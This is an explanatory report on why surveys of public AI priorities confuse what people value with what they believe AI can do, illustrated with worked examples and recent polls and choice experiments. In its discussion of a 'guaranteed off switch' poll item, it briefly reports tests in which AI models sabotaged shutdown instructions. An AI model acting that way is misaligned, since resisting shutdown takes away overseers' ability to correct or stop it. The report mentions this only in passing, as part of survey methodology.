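# How beliefs about AI capability affect surveys of what people value in AI

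## What a question about AI priorities asks

Surveys of AI priorities measure what people want from artificial intelligence and what they would give up to get it. Polling firms, political scientists, economists and AI companies run them. Respondents weigh goods such as safety, privacy, human control, accuracy and innovation, and their answers influence laws, products and the training of AI systems. Each answer depends on both what the respondent cares about and what they think AI can do. Many questionnaires don't describe AI's capabilities, so respondents have to imagine them.

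Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports an ordinary example of a question about AI priorities, which Gallup asked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank on technology and national security. Respondents chose whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities ...", or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. The question did not specify how capable AI is now, how capable it might become, or which rules were at stake.

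Suppose that Maria and Daniel answer this question, and that they care about the same things to the same degree. Both want medical progress, and both would hate to see their personal data leak. Maria has used a chatbot twice, found that it invented a train connection, and thinks of AI as a clumsy writing aid. Slower development would only mean waiting another year or two for a better one, so Maria chooses to keep the rules. Daniel thinks AI is already close to the level of a good doctor or engineer. Slower development could mean that a treatment for his sister's illness arrives years late, so Daniel chooses speed. A pollster who treats their answers as a measure of their values will wrongly conclude that Maria is cautious and Daniel is not, when they differ only in what they think AI can do.

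The effect could also be the reverse. Someone who thinks AI is weak may see no point in safety rules, and someone who thinks it is near human level may want them because a powerful system could do a lot of damage. So a pollster can't fix the problem with a standard correction, such as shifting the answers of everyone who thinks AI is weak a few points toward speed. Interviewing more people wouldn't help either, since a difference in values and a difference in beliefs can produce the same answers. False beliefs can also affect answers, so Maria's answer reflects what she thinks about current systems even if she is quite wrong about them.

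### Values, beliefs and stated preferences

This report uses four terms to distinguish these things. A *value weight* is how much a person cares about one outcome (an error, a privacy loss, a minute saved) relative to another. A commuter who would wait ten extra minutes for a taxi to keep their location private has a fairly high value weight on privacy relative to time. A *capability belief* is what a person thinks an AI system can do now or by a given date, including how well, how reliably and under what control. Maria and Daniel have the same value weights but different capability beliefs.

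A *stated preference* is what a person says they would choose or support, rather than what others observe them doing. A *tradeoff question* is a survey question in which the respondent must give up some of one good to get more of another. Gallup's question is a tradeoff question, and the answer to it is a stated preference. That answer depends on both the respondent's value weights and their capability beliefs, which the question does not measure separately.

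Careful, honest respondents should take the facts into account, as they see them, before saying what they would support. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) builds this into its definition of preferences as "sufficiently stable to guide decisions, yet sensitive to context and information". The definition is reasonable for policy preferences, but it means that they depend partly on what respondents believe about the facts, so they should not be read as value weights.

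### The forms such questions take

In a *rating* question, respondents score each item separately. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll in which the AP-NORC Center, a US polling centre, asked how high a priority the government should give to aims such as keeping AI under human control, protecting workers, promoting innovation and competing with other countries. Respondents could call every aim extremely important without giving anything up, so this was not a tradeoff question.

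In a *ranking* question, respondents put items in order or choose a shortlist. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI model Claude, had Americans pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. The same survey used a rating question for fears, in which respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them and scored their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic rightly warns readers against comparing the two sets of numbers, since respondents could pick only three hopes but could mark every harm that concerned them.

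In a *forced choice* question, respondents pick one of two positions, usually with a "not sure" option. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), US voters chose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, and then between the same standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) offered a simpler choice between companies building AI slowly and getting it right, even if breakthroughs came later, and building it quickly and making mistakes along the way. Agree/disagree items look similar but are less demanding, since they present one statement and often mention no downside.

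A *vignette* is a short description of a hypothetical case that respondents judge, with details that researchers vary at random. Two details with two versions each make four vignettes, and comparing the answers shows how much each detail mattered. *Access to Resources Shapes Maternal Decision Making*, which uses the method outside AI, gives a larger example, in which one detail with two versions and three details with four versions each make 128 vignettes, too many for one person to read. Scenarios serve a related purpose in AI surveys. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), for example, put tradeoffs such as fairness against privacy into cases about insurance, a job, a mortgage and prison.

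In a *choice experiment*, also called a conjoint or discrete choice experiment, respondents choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature. *How different types of environmentalists are perceived* sets out the usual terms. A *profile* is a whole option, an *attribute* is a feature and a *level* is the value a feature takes. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in their aim (innovation or safety), in whether governments or technology firms would be in charge, and in whether regulation would be national or international. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both.

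Finally, researchers can ask about *willingness to pay*. In *contingent valuation*, a survey method that economists developed for goods without a market price, people say what they would pay for a described change, such as a lower risk. For AI, researchers might ask customers how much more they would pay in insurance premiums to have a human check every automated decision on a claim. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, by Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, gives recommendations for both contingent valuation and choice experiments, mainly for studies of the environment and human health.

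*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) uses rating, ranking and a choice experiment to study how users want companies to handle personal data when checking AI systems for unfairness. It calls the importance measured by the choice experiment "revealed" and the importance measured by the ranking "stated". These labels can mislead, because both are stated preferences in the sense used here, since both come from what people say in a survey. The study argues that the choice experiment, unlike ranking, prompts realistic tradeoffs. That is a fair argument, but a choice in a realistic tradeoff can still depend on an unstated belief. For example, a respondent who picks the option with stronger data protection presumably thinks that the protection works.

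### Five beliefs that can enter an answer

People hold several kinds of beliefs about AI capability, and these can vary independently. A person may think that AI is superb at diagnosis and also that nobody can keep it under control. A single question about how "advanced" AI is would not separate these beliefs. At least five beliefs matter for questions about priorities.

One is about *accuracy*, meaning how often the system gets things right. The Axios question mentions mistakes along the way but not how many or how bad, so respondents have to guess. YouGov (2026) asked directly how far people trust AI to "provide accurate information". For each of 14 kinds of work, Anthropic asked respondents how well they thought AI "could perform this task today", and then how much AI involvement they would want in their own jobs. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University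 of Maryland, instead told respondents about AI's failures before asking about policy, saying that some programs had given incorrect information, made flawed decisions or treated some groups in a biased way. This gives respondents a more similar starting point, but without failure rates they still have to guess how common these problems are.

Beliefs about *control* concern whether a system does what its operators intend and whether the operators keep it in check. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) treats trust in the technology separately from trust in the government and AI companies to control it, and uses both to predict support for slowing AI down. This separation is sensible because someone can trust an AI system but distrust its owner. Control beliefs also affect simple ratings like AP-NORC's, since a respondent who has never imagined AI escaping human control may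 not rank control among the urgent priorities.

A question may also offer a *safeguard*, and the meaning of the answer then depends on whether the respondent thinks the safeguard works. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed or disagreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The institute acknowledges in its report that the item named no mechanism, and it describes reliable shutdown as an open problem, citing tests in which models sabotaged shutdown instructions. A voter who assumes that engineers know how to build a guaranteed off switch is endorsing a safety feature that is easy to add, while one who doubts it may be expressing a wish or supporting a ban on any system that cannot have one. The same ambiguity affects the condition that developers should wait until superhuman AI is "proven safe and controllable", a phrase from the Future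 of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). This condition is a short delay to someone who expects the proof next year, but a permanent prohibition to someone who thinks no such proof is possible.

Respondents may also doubt that the stated tradeoff exists. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 Change Research poll that asked voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result. Politicians who oppose strict rules argue that regulation carries this risk, but respondents may not believe them. A voter who doubts the risk can choose strict rules without expecting to give anything up, yet the answer looks like a decision to put safety above national advantage. Gallup's question has the same weakness, since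 respondents can read the words "even if it means" without believing that the stated downside is real. Belief in the tradeoff counts as a capability belief because it concerns what developers can achieve while following the rules.

The last belief is about *how fast the technology will improve*. When asked about AI rules, respondents may think of today's systems or those of five years from now, and those who expect little change will see less difference between the two. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the poll behind the Future of Life Institute's results, included questions about when more advanced systems would arrive, with answers from "already exists" to "never". Unlike Gallup, the pollsters also described the systems. Respondents read that "Expert-level AI" would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and that "Superhuman AI" would far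 exceed the best human performance. These descriptions remove much of the guesswork about how capable the systems would be. But they are not neutral about speed, because the description of Superhuman AI included a forecast, attributed to many AI researchers, that the step up from Expert-level AI could take months or even weeks.

### Who relies on the answers

Legislators hear about these surveys mostly from people trying to influence them. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, says that voters "want lawmakers to act". The Future of Life Institute calls its results a "clear mandate for policymakers". Elected officials have good reasons to listen. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that public preferences affect which options officials can credibly pursue, and that people are more likely to comply with rules that match their preferences.

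Public support that rests on a belief can disappear when the belief changes. A legislator who takes Maria's answer for a deep commitment to caution may write a strict law that she stops supporting once a chatbot solves a hard problem for her. The legislator may also choose the wrong remedy. Independent testing might satisfy voters who oppose AI in parole decisions because they think it makes too many errors, but it would not satisfy voters who think only a human being should decide on another person's freedom.

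Companies face a similar choice when they design products. Anthropic says that the more clearly it can measure the public's hopes and concerns, the better it and other companies can meet them. Workers might say, for example, that they don't want AI to handle customer complaints. If they think it would do the job badly, a company could improve the system and show them the results. But if they think an angry customer deserves a person, a better system won't address their objection, and a company would waste money building one. A company could also make the opposite mistake and drop a product that people would have welcomed had they known how well it worked. Anthropic also plans to repeat its survey as AI models become more capable, so answers may change from year to year even if what people value stays the same.

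Misreading people's judgments perhaps matters most when researchers use them to shape AI models, because the mistake can affect how a model behaves. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of a set of prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI admits that participants judged the responses in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Its internal reviewers also had to consider things the rankings could not show, such as whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent.

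Participants may well have held different beliefs about what the model can do. Someone who ranks a frank answer about poisons first may value openness very highly, or may assume that the model can tell a novelist from a poisoner. Developers also train models directly on such comparisons. If raters favour confident answers because they think the model is rarely wrong, training will reward confidence even when the model is wrong.

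## Theory: why answers alone cannot separate beliefs from values

Economists often write the combination of values and beliefs behind a person's answer as a sum:

*support = (weight 1 × believed change 1) + (weight 2 × believed change 2) + … + fixed term*

Each believed change is a difference the person thinks the AI would make, such as minutes saved or errors added. The weights are value weights, which are negative for bad outcomes. A person favours the option if their total is above zero and opposes it if the total is below zero.

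The fixed term covers everything that does not depend on results, such as the view that only a human should decide on parole. A *principle-based objection* like this one remains however well the person believes the system works. A *performance-based objection* comes from the rest of the sum and disappears if the person comes to believe the system works well enough.

Suppose a company asks its staff whether an AI assistant should act without a human approving each task. Everyone agrees that skipping approval saves one minute per task. Ana thinks an added error is as bad as 100 lost minutes, and she believes the error rate would rise by 0.5 percentage points. Over 1,000 tasks, she expects to save 1,000 minutes and see five more errors, which she considers as bad as losing 500 minutes. That is a net gain of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 minutes per task, so Ana is in favour.

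Ben minds errors as much as Ana does but believes they would rise by 2 points. His total is 1 − 2 = −1, so he is against. Cleo shares Ana's belief about errors but thinks each one is as bad as 400 lost minutes, which also gives 1 − 2 = −1. A fourth colleague, Dina, agrees with Ana about everything so far but thinks a person should answer for whatever the company does. If that objection is worth −1.5, Dina's total is also −1.

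| | Cost of an error, in minutes | Believed added errors per 1,000 tasks | Fixed term | Total per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Ben | 100 | 20 | 0 | −1 |
| Cleo | 400 | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Dina | 100 | 5 | −1.5 | −1 |

Ben, Cleo and Dina all answer "no", but different things would change their minds. Ben would agree if a trial convinced him that errors rise by only 0.5 points. Cleo already believes that, and would agree only if the rise were below 0.25 points. Dina would still refuse, at −0.5, if there were no added errors. A large enough benefit could outweigh her objection, which is equivalent to only 1.5 minutes. Someone who would refuse under any circumstances also answers "no", but their fixed term is bigger than any benefit they can imagine.

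### Why more answers do not help

In statistics, data *identify* a quantity if enough data would determine its value. The company's survey does not identify how much its staff mind errors, however many employees answer it. Opposition would be 100 percent whether every employee were like Ben or every employee were like Cleo.

More detailed questions may not help either. The company could ask whether people would accept the change if it saved two minutes per task, or three, and find the point at which each person switches. Ben, Cleo and Dina all switch when the saving passes two minutes. If the company ignores fixed terms, it learns that each of them considers the added errors they expect as bad as losing two minutes per task. But that figure is a weight multiplied by a belief. It could be 100 minutes times 2 percent, 400 times 0.5 percent, or 1,000 times 0.2 percent. A choice experiment that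 varied a dozen features would have the same problem if it left respondents to guess the error rate.

The answers do rule some things out. Anyone who has no fixed objection and turns down a one-minute saving must think the added errors outweigh the minute saved per task. If the company knew that this person minds an error as much as Ana does, it could infer that they expect errors to rise by more than one point. But it needs to know either the person's beliefs or their weights before it can use the answers to learn about the other.

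### The same problem in economics and decision theory

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to infer people's preferences from their choices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness.

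Manski imagined six types of proposer. Three are selfish and three care equally about both players' payoffs, and within each group the three have different expectations about which offers the other player will accept. With $100 to divide, four of the six types offer $50. A selfish proposer offers half if they think the chance of acceptance climbs from zero to certainty as the offer rises to $50. They would offer only $25 if they thought even an offer of nothing had a 50 percent chance of acceptance. So an even split may come from a fair person or from a selfish one worried about refusal.

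A wrong assumption about beliefs can also lead to a wrong conclusion about values. Manski's other example is the decision to go to college. Some economists assumed that students take their own ability into account when they estimate how much a degree would raise their earnings. If students don't do this, an economist who assumes they do may conclude from the students' choices that they don't care about earnings.

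Researchers usually get around this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which leaves only their preferences to infer. Manski considers this assumption "hopelessly optimistic" as a general rule. A student estimating the value of a degree faces the same problem as labour economists, who disagree about the answer. Pollsters make the same assumption when they take for granted that respondents know what AI can do, and AI changes much faster than the value of a degree. Manski recommends asking people directly for their expectations, as probabilities. Economists have increasingly done this since the early 1990s for events such as losing a job or becoming a victim of crime. For people who are too unsure to name one probability, he suggests asking for a range.

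The closest parallel to Ben and Cleo comes from research on discrimination. An employer may treat a group worse out of dislike for its members or out of a belief that they do worse work. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) show that these two causes are much harder to tell apart when the belief may be false. In their model, an employer sees each applicant's test score, combines it with a belief about the average productivity of the applicant's group, and hires anyone whose expected productivity is above a threshold. A prejudiced employer sets a higher threshold for one group.

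Suppose an employer hires from group M at a score of 6.25 but demands 6.75 from group F. With the numbers Bohren and colleagues use, an unprejudiced employer would do this if they believed that average productivity was 5 in group M and 3 in group F. An employer who believed that both groups averaged 5 would do the same if they required an expected productivity of 6 from group M and 6.4 from group F. Infinitely many other combinations of beliefs and requirements lead to the same cutoffs, and the paper calls the full set an *isodiscrimination curve*. Hiring records can show which curve an employer is on, but not the employer's position on it.

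Researchers often try to separate an employer's beliefs from prejudice by measuring how productive the groups really are. This works only if the employer's beliefs are accurate. If group F really averages 4.5 and the unprejudiced employer wrongly believes it averages 3, a researcher who assumes accurate beliefs will calculate a bar of 6.3 for group F and report a prejudice that does not exist. The company with the AI assistant could make the same mistake. If errors really rise by 0.5 percentage points and the company assumes that Ben knows this, it will conclude from his two-minute switching point that he considers an error as bad as losing 400 minutes, which is Cleo's view and not his.

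This mistake may be common. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on discrimination that ten leading economics journals published between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 49 tested whether discrimination came from preferences or beliefs, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

They also showed how much this can matter in an experiment where 577 participants acted as employers and made wage offers to people who had taken a 50-question maths test. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had scored equally well, so the standard method would have attributed the gap to a preference against Americans. But when the researchers asked employers about their beliefs, they found that employers expected Americans to have scored much worse. Most of the apparent preference came from this mistaken belief. After learning the true averages, employers changed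 their offers to further workers in the direction one would expect if they were correcting an error.

Decision theorists have found a version of the problem that also affects bets. Which bet someone prefers depends both on how likely they think each outcome is and on how much they would value the money if it happened. Suppose a translator is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if AI can do their whole job in five years and a ticket that pays $100 if it can't. If $100 would be worth the same to them in both cases, they think the two outcomes are equally likely. But if AI would take their job, and $100 would be worth twice as much to them without it, they think the chance of losing it is only one in three, because one third times two equals two thirds times one.

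Decision theorists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*, because how much a payoff is worth depends on which state of the world comes about. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that if one set of probabilities accounts for a person's choices, any other set that gives no state a probability of zero can predict exactly the same choices, provided the values of the payoffs are adjusted to match. The choices therefore identify probabilities and values only as a pair.

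Baccelli describes ways to separate beliefs from values when people can influence the outcome or depart from standard expected utility theory, but these need further assumptions. If someone follows the standard theory and can't influence the outcome, their choices alone never separate the two. This is a serious difficulty for economists who want to rely only on observed behaviour, not on what people tell them. Survey researchers don't have this restriction, so they can ask the translator, "How likely do you think it is that AI will take your job?"

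The translator's case also shows a weakness in the formula, which treats weights as fixed when beliefs change. Someone who starts to expect very powerful AI may care more about each error, because they imagine such a system controlling a power grid instead of a spreadsheet. They may also care less about saving a minute at work if they think the work will soon disappear.

### Data that could separate the two

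Ben's answer depends on three unknowns: his weight on errors, his belief about errors and his fixed term. Even if the company knows exactly where he switches, it needs more information to work out all three. Several kinds of data could provide it, but each requires its own assumption.

- Researchers can measure the belief by asking Ben how many more errors he expects per 1,000 tasks. If he says 20 and has no fixed objection, his two-minute switching point means that an error costs him 100 minutes. For this to work, Ben has to report his belief accurately, and researchers have to ask about every belief that affects his answer.
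- They can put the error rate in the question. If the company tells everyone that errors will rise by 0.5 points, Ben should now agree, while Cleo and Dina should still object. A question about a system that adds no errors would then separate Cleo, who would agree, from Dina, who wouldn't. This works only if respondents accept the figures and don't change their other assumptions.
- They can measure the weight in a setting without AI, for example by asking how much extra time Ben would spend to prevent an error by a colleague. This assumes that he minds an AI's error exactly as much as a colleague's.
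- They can give some respondents, chosen at random, evidence about how well the system works, and see how both beliefs and answers change. This assumes that the evidence affects answers only by changing the belief in question.

Stating the error rate does not fully solve the problem, because no question can state everything. Weber points out in *Commentary on "Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios"* that real decisions have such a rich context that any scenario a researcher describes is "bound to be incomplete". Respondents may have their own expectations about the missing details. For instance, Ben could accept the stated error rate and still assume that the errors would be harder to spot than human ones.

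Giving people random information has a less obvious problem, which is that standard methods can underestimate the average effect of a belief. Balla-Elliott (2025), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, writes each person's answer as a belief multiplied by the effect of that belief, plus a remainder. For Ben, the effect of the belief is his weight on errors, and the remainder contains the minute saved and any fixed term. Standard methods average these effects across people, giving more weight to those whose beliefs change more. People for whom a belief matters a lot have often looked into it already, so new information hardly changes their beliefs and the standard estimate nearly leaves them out. Balla-Elliott reanalysed six recent studies and found that the average effect was larger than the standard estimate in five of them, and more than twice as large in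 two.

A researcher may find that information about AI barely changes support and wrongly conclude that beliefs hardly matter. Studies that both measure and change beliefs can estimate the weights and the fixed term. Developers who train models on human comparisons need the same kind of additional data.

### When the influence of beliefs is an error

Even if Ben is wrong about the error rate, whether the survey is wrong depends on what the company says it has measured. If it reports that Ben cares more about accuracy than Ana does, his belief has distorted the result, because the two of them would make the same trade if they agreed on the facts. If it reports that Ben currently opposes the change, the report is correct, and removing the effect of his belief from his answer would make the report false.

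The case for removing the effect of beliefs from survey answers is strongest when a government or company intends to act on people's values and has better information than they do. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, argues that people sometimes fear things that pose little danger and ignore serious risks, and that governments need not act on a fear just because people have it. He writes, "Democracies respond to people's values, not their errors".

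*Trouble in Happyville* (Portney, 1992) tests this view with a thought experiment. All 1,000 adults in the town of Happyville believe that a natural substance in their drinking water may be giving people cancer, and each would truly pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The world's ten best risk assessors find no evidence that it causes cancer, but the residents distrust officials and remain frightened. Is removing the substance worth $1 million a year, or nothing?

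The residents have an ordinary desire to avoid cancer, but they would be paying for a reduction in risk that, as far as the experts can tell, would not happen. Portney then changes the story so that a company put the substance in the water, and asks whether a court should make the company pay $1 million a year in damages. I suspect many people who would let the residents buy their filter would hesitate to make the company pay for a cancer risk that nobody can find.

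But even a regulator who trusts the experts may have to act on the residents' beliefs. *Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) compares a "populist" director, who adopts the residents' beliefs, with a "paternalistic" one, who relies on his or her own. The populist invests in cleaning the water. The paternalist does too under some conditions, for example if frightened residents would otherwise spend more on bottled water than a filter would cost. Similarly, a hospital that thinks an AI system's diagnoses don't need checking might still have a doctor check them, because patients would otherwise stay away.

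Beliefs can also make agreement look more solid than it is. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin describes a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some dislike the old way of life and expect an influx of foreign goods and people to end it. The others love it and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* and argues that it gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces a family of impossibility theorems about collective decisions to the way disagreements about tastes and beliefs can cancel out.

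A majority for strict AI rules could be spurious in the same way. Some supporters may want AI to slow down and believe that rules will slow it, while others may want AI everywhere and believe that rules will make the public trust it. Whatever the rules do, some of these supporters will get the opposite of what they wanted. If they had voted for the rules in a referendum, there would still be a good case for passing them, and Mongin accepts that spurious agreement does not undermine the principle that citizens may decide for themselves. But people who answer a poll have not decided anything, so their answers don't have the authority of a vote.

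There is also a simple argument for leaving beliefs in. Careful respondents consider what a policy would do before they support it, and a legislator who wants to know whether voters will back a bill next month needs voters' actual answers. Removing respondents' beliefs also means substituting someone else's. Portney made this easy by supplying ten experts who all agree. No comparable panel could settle what AI will be able to do in five years, so it is often unclear which respondents are wrong.

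A more ambitious argument denies that values and beliefs can be separated so neatly. *Fear of Democracy* (Braman, Kahan, Slovic and Gastil, 2006) describes *cultural cognition*, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's view of how society should be. Ben, for example, might expect many errors partly because he dislikes the idea of a machine acting unsupervised. If the public's fears express its values, experts who set aside those fears also set aside those values. Kahan and Slovic (2006) conclude in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a real commitment to democracy "forbids simply dismissing such perceptions". Sunstein replies that cultural cognition is a kind of flawed reasoning, in which people copy those around them and let their moral commitments influence their judgments of fact.

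Kahan and his colleagues are right that a belief can be evidence of a value, but it is poor evidence, because plenty of people who expect many errors have only heard bad things about the system. If Ben dislikes unsupervised machines, that belongs in his fixed term, where the company could recognise it as a dislike. Bohren and colleagues propose testing employers by giving them credible information and seeing whether their behaviour changes, and the same test would suit Ben. Someone who was only misinformed should adjust, but someone whose belief masks a dislike probably won't. The test could fail as it would have in Happyville, where residents ignored excellent evidence because they distrusted the officials who presented it. If Ben sees the company's error figures and still says no, he may have a principled objection, or he may not believe the company.

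## Polls and choice experiments that leave capability unstated

Researchers who survey the public about AI priorities seldom tell respondents how well the systems work, so they rarely learn how people react to that information. Respondents may read what people use AI for, which principles its developers followed or which dangers a law would address. When they then choose between safety and innovation, or between rules and no rules, they rely on what they already believe about how well AI works.

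### How a choice experiment isolates one feature

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran their choice experiment on AI regulation with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". The proposals also varied in who writes the rules and whether the rules are national or international, which made eight possible proposals. Each respondent compared nine pairs, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

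A computer picks each proposal's features at random, so about half of the safety proposals are international, and so are about half of the innovation proposals. If people like international rules, that preference raises support for both aims equally, and the remaining difference in support comes from the aim itself. If most of the safety proposals happened to be international, the same preference would make safety look more popular than it is.

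Researchers often report the result as a *marginal mean*, the share of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose, averaged over the other features. Respondents had to pick one proposal from each pair, so a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50 percent. The marginal mean was about 56 percent for safety and 44 percent for innovation, which Lundgren and Tallberg report as a gap of 12 percentage points. The other two gaps, one favouring government rules and the other international rules, were only about three points each.

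When safety and innovation were compared directly, respondents chose safety more often than the 12-point gap suggests. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice, and these pairs pulled both averages toward 50 percent. The published figures imply that in the remaining pairs, respondents chose safety over innovation about 61 percent of the time.

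Respondents read fairly little about the AI they were regulating. They first read that AI lets machines do things that usually need human intelligence, such as guiding cars or analysing medical data. Before the policing questions, they read that police use AI to recognise faces and predict where crime might occur, and that some people expect it to improve efficiency and security while others worry about bias and privacy. They did not read how often facial recognition picks out the wrong person. The warfare text mentioned missile systems that can operate "with limited or no human oversight", but not how often such systems hit the wrong target.

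Lundgren and Tallberg gave benefits and risks similar space in these texts, partly to support *information equivalence*, the condition that versions of a scenario differ only in respondents' beliefs about the feature being varied. But a balanced text doesn't give everyone the same beliefs about AI. The proposals also stated only a purpose, so respondents had to guess how much safer a safety rule would make them and how much it would reduce innovation, if at all.

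Random assignment shows that the safety aim caused the extra choices, but not why the effect was that size. People value a safety proposal more if they mind harm a lot, but also if they expect a lot of it.

### Why worried respondents choose safety more often

Before the experiment, respondents rated whether AI "presents an opportunity or a risk to human society" on a seven-point scale. Those who leaned toward risk preferred safety to innovation by a wider margin than those who leaned toward opportunity. The margin was also wider among people who found AI's consequences unpredictable, and among people who expected AI to affect them personally for the worse. (Lundgren and Tallberg summarise this last result as being about people who find AI "personally consequential", but they compared people who expected a bad effect with people who expected a good one.)

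They conclude that people's perceptions of AI shape their preferences, and that these preferences will probably change as people encounter AI's effects. It is plausible that beliefs about AI explain the result, but differences in what people value would also fit the data, as in the example of the colleagues who disagreed about the AI assistant.

Suppose a safety rule would halve the errors that each person expects. Ana expects five added errors per 1,000 tasks, so she expects the rule to prevent 2.5, which she values at 250 minutes. Ben expects 20 errors, so he expects the rule to prevent ten, which he values at 1,000 minutes. Cleo expects only five, but she minds each error four times as much as Ana does, so she also values the rule at 1,000 minutes. Ben and Cleo are both more likely than Ana to call AI a risk, and both have more reason to choose the safety proposal. A researcher who compared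 worried respondents with relaxed ones would find the same wider margin whether the worried group expected more errors, like Ben, or minded each error more, like Cleo.

The two groups may differ in other ways, because Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals, not people's views of AI. Respondents who saw AI as a risk tended to have less confidence in technology companies (correlation −0.37). Some may have chosen safety because they don't trust the industry, whatever they think of its products.

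Differences between countries are just as hard to interpret. The gap between safety and innovation was 22 points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany and 17 in the United States, but only three in India and one in China, neither statistically significant. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may more strongly prefer growth driven by technology, which would be a difference in values. But Chinese respondents were also the most inclined to see AI as an opportunity, so perhaps they expected fewer harms for a safety rule to prevent.

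About 3,300 respondents answered three factual questions about AI correctly, and their preference for safety was similar to everyone else's. The questions asked them to identify face recognition as an AI application, Anthropic as an AI company and convincing fake videos as a feared consequence of AI. Someone could answer all three correctly whether they think AI is hopeless at their job or expect it to replace them next year, so the result doesn't show that beliefs about capability hardly matter.

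### Eleven principles and an unknown error rate

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked people about AI products instead of regulation. Their 829 participants lived in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each imagined one situation in which AI helped with a medical diagnosis, assessed a bank loan or taught a course, and then chose 11 times between two AI systems. Each system came with four ethical principles picked at random from a list of 11. A few short phrases explained each principle, such as "user data is secure & protected" for privacy.

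From most to least preferred, the principles were:

1. privacy
2. justice and fairness
3. transparency
4. trust
5. non-maleficence (avoiding harm)
6. responsibility
7. dignity
8. beneficence (doing good)
9. freedom and autonomy
10. sustainability
11. solidarity

The researchers' statistical model gives each principle a score, and people are more likely to choose the system whose principles have the higher total. The differences between scores were modest. If two systems differed only in that one offered privacy and the other offered solidarity, the scores imply that people would choose the one with privacy about 56 percent of the time.

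Carroll and colleagues do not report telling participants that the two systems performed equally well. Participants may therefore have treated the principles as clues to performance. Under trust, they read that a system was "predictable and reliable", which partly describes how well it works. Under non-maleficence, they read that it "avoids any harm, even unintentional". A wrong diagnosis is an unintentional harm, so a patient may have chosen this system because it seemed more accurate.

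Participants could also have guessed that a principle makes a system worse. One patient might suspect that a system with strict privacy rules has less data and misses more diseases, while another expects no such loss. If both choose privacy, the experiment records the same choice, even though only the first believed they were accepting a greater risk of a missed disease to get it.

The researchers also grouped participants by their pattern of choices, and four groups fitted the data best. Thirteen percent of participants cared mainly about privacy, 8 percent cared mainly about avoiding harm, and 32 percent had moderate preferences for almost everything on the list. The largest group, 47 percent, had almost no preferences apart from a slight one for responsibility, defined as developers accepting legal liability for malfunctions and supporting whistleblowers. Carroll and colleagues call this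 group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members may trust institutions to oversee AI.

Distrust of AI companies could also explain the result. A promise of privacy makes a system more appealing only if people expect it to change something. Someone who cares intensely about privacy but thinks every company eventually leaks data will ignore the promise, and will choose like someone who doesn't care about privacy. The choices of people who clicked through the questions without much thought would look the same. Legal liability may be the only item on the list that a cynic could value, because it matters most when the other promises fail. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that users may wonder whether a "privacy focused" label is just marketing, and that they did not measure participants' certainty.

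Preferences also depended on the situation. Avoiding harm became much more important in medicine, and fairness became the top principle for bank loans. In education, participants gave less weight than average to fairness, transparency and avoiding harm. People may mind a wrong diagnosis more than a bad lesson, or they may think medical AI is more likely to go wrong.

Neither AI literacy nor general attitudes to AI predicted which group a participant belonged to. This is weak evidence about capability beliefs, because participants rated their own literacy, for example whether they were "relatively proficient in the field of AI". The attitude questions were about whether AI would improve their life and work and whether it was good for humanity. Two people could answer all of these questions identically and still disagree about how often an AI doctor gets a diagnosis wrong.

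### Forced choices about regulation

Organisations that want stronger AI rules pay for some of the most quoted polls. The AI Policy Institute describes its work as independent research, but it also promotes the results. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, for example, it announced that the public "overwhelmingly" favours federal oversight. A sponsor's opinion is a good reason to read a poll's questions closely, though it doesn't make the poll wrong.

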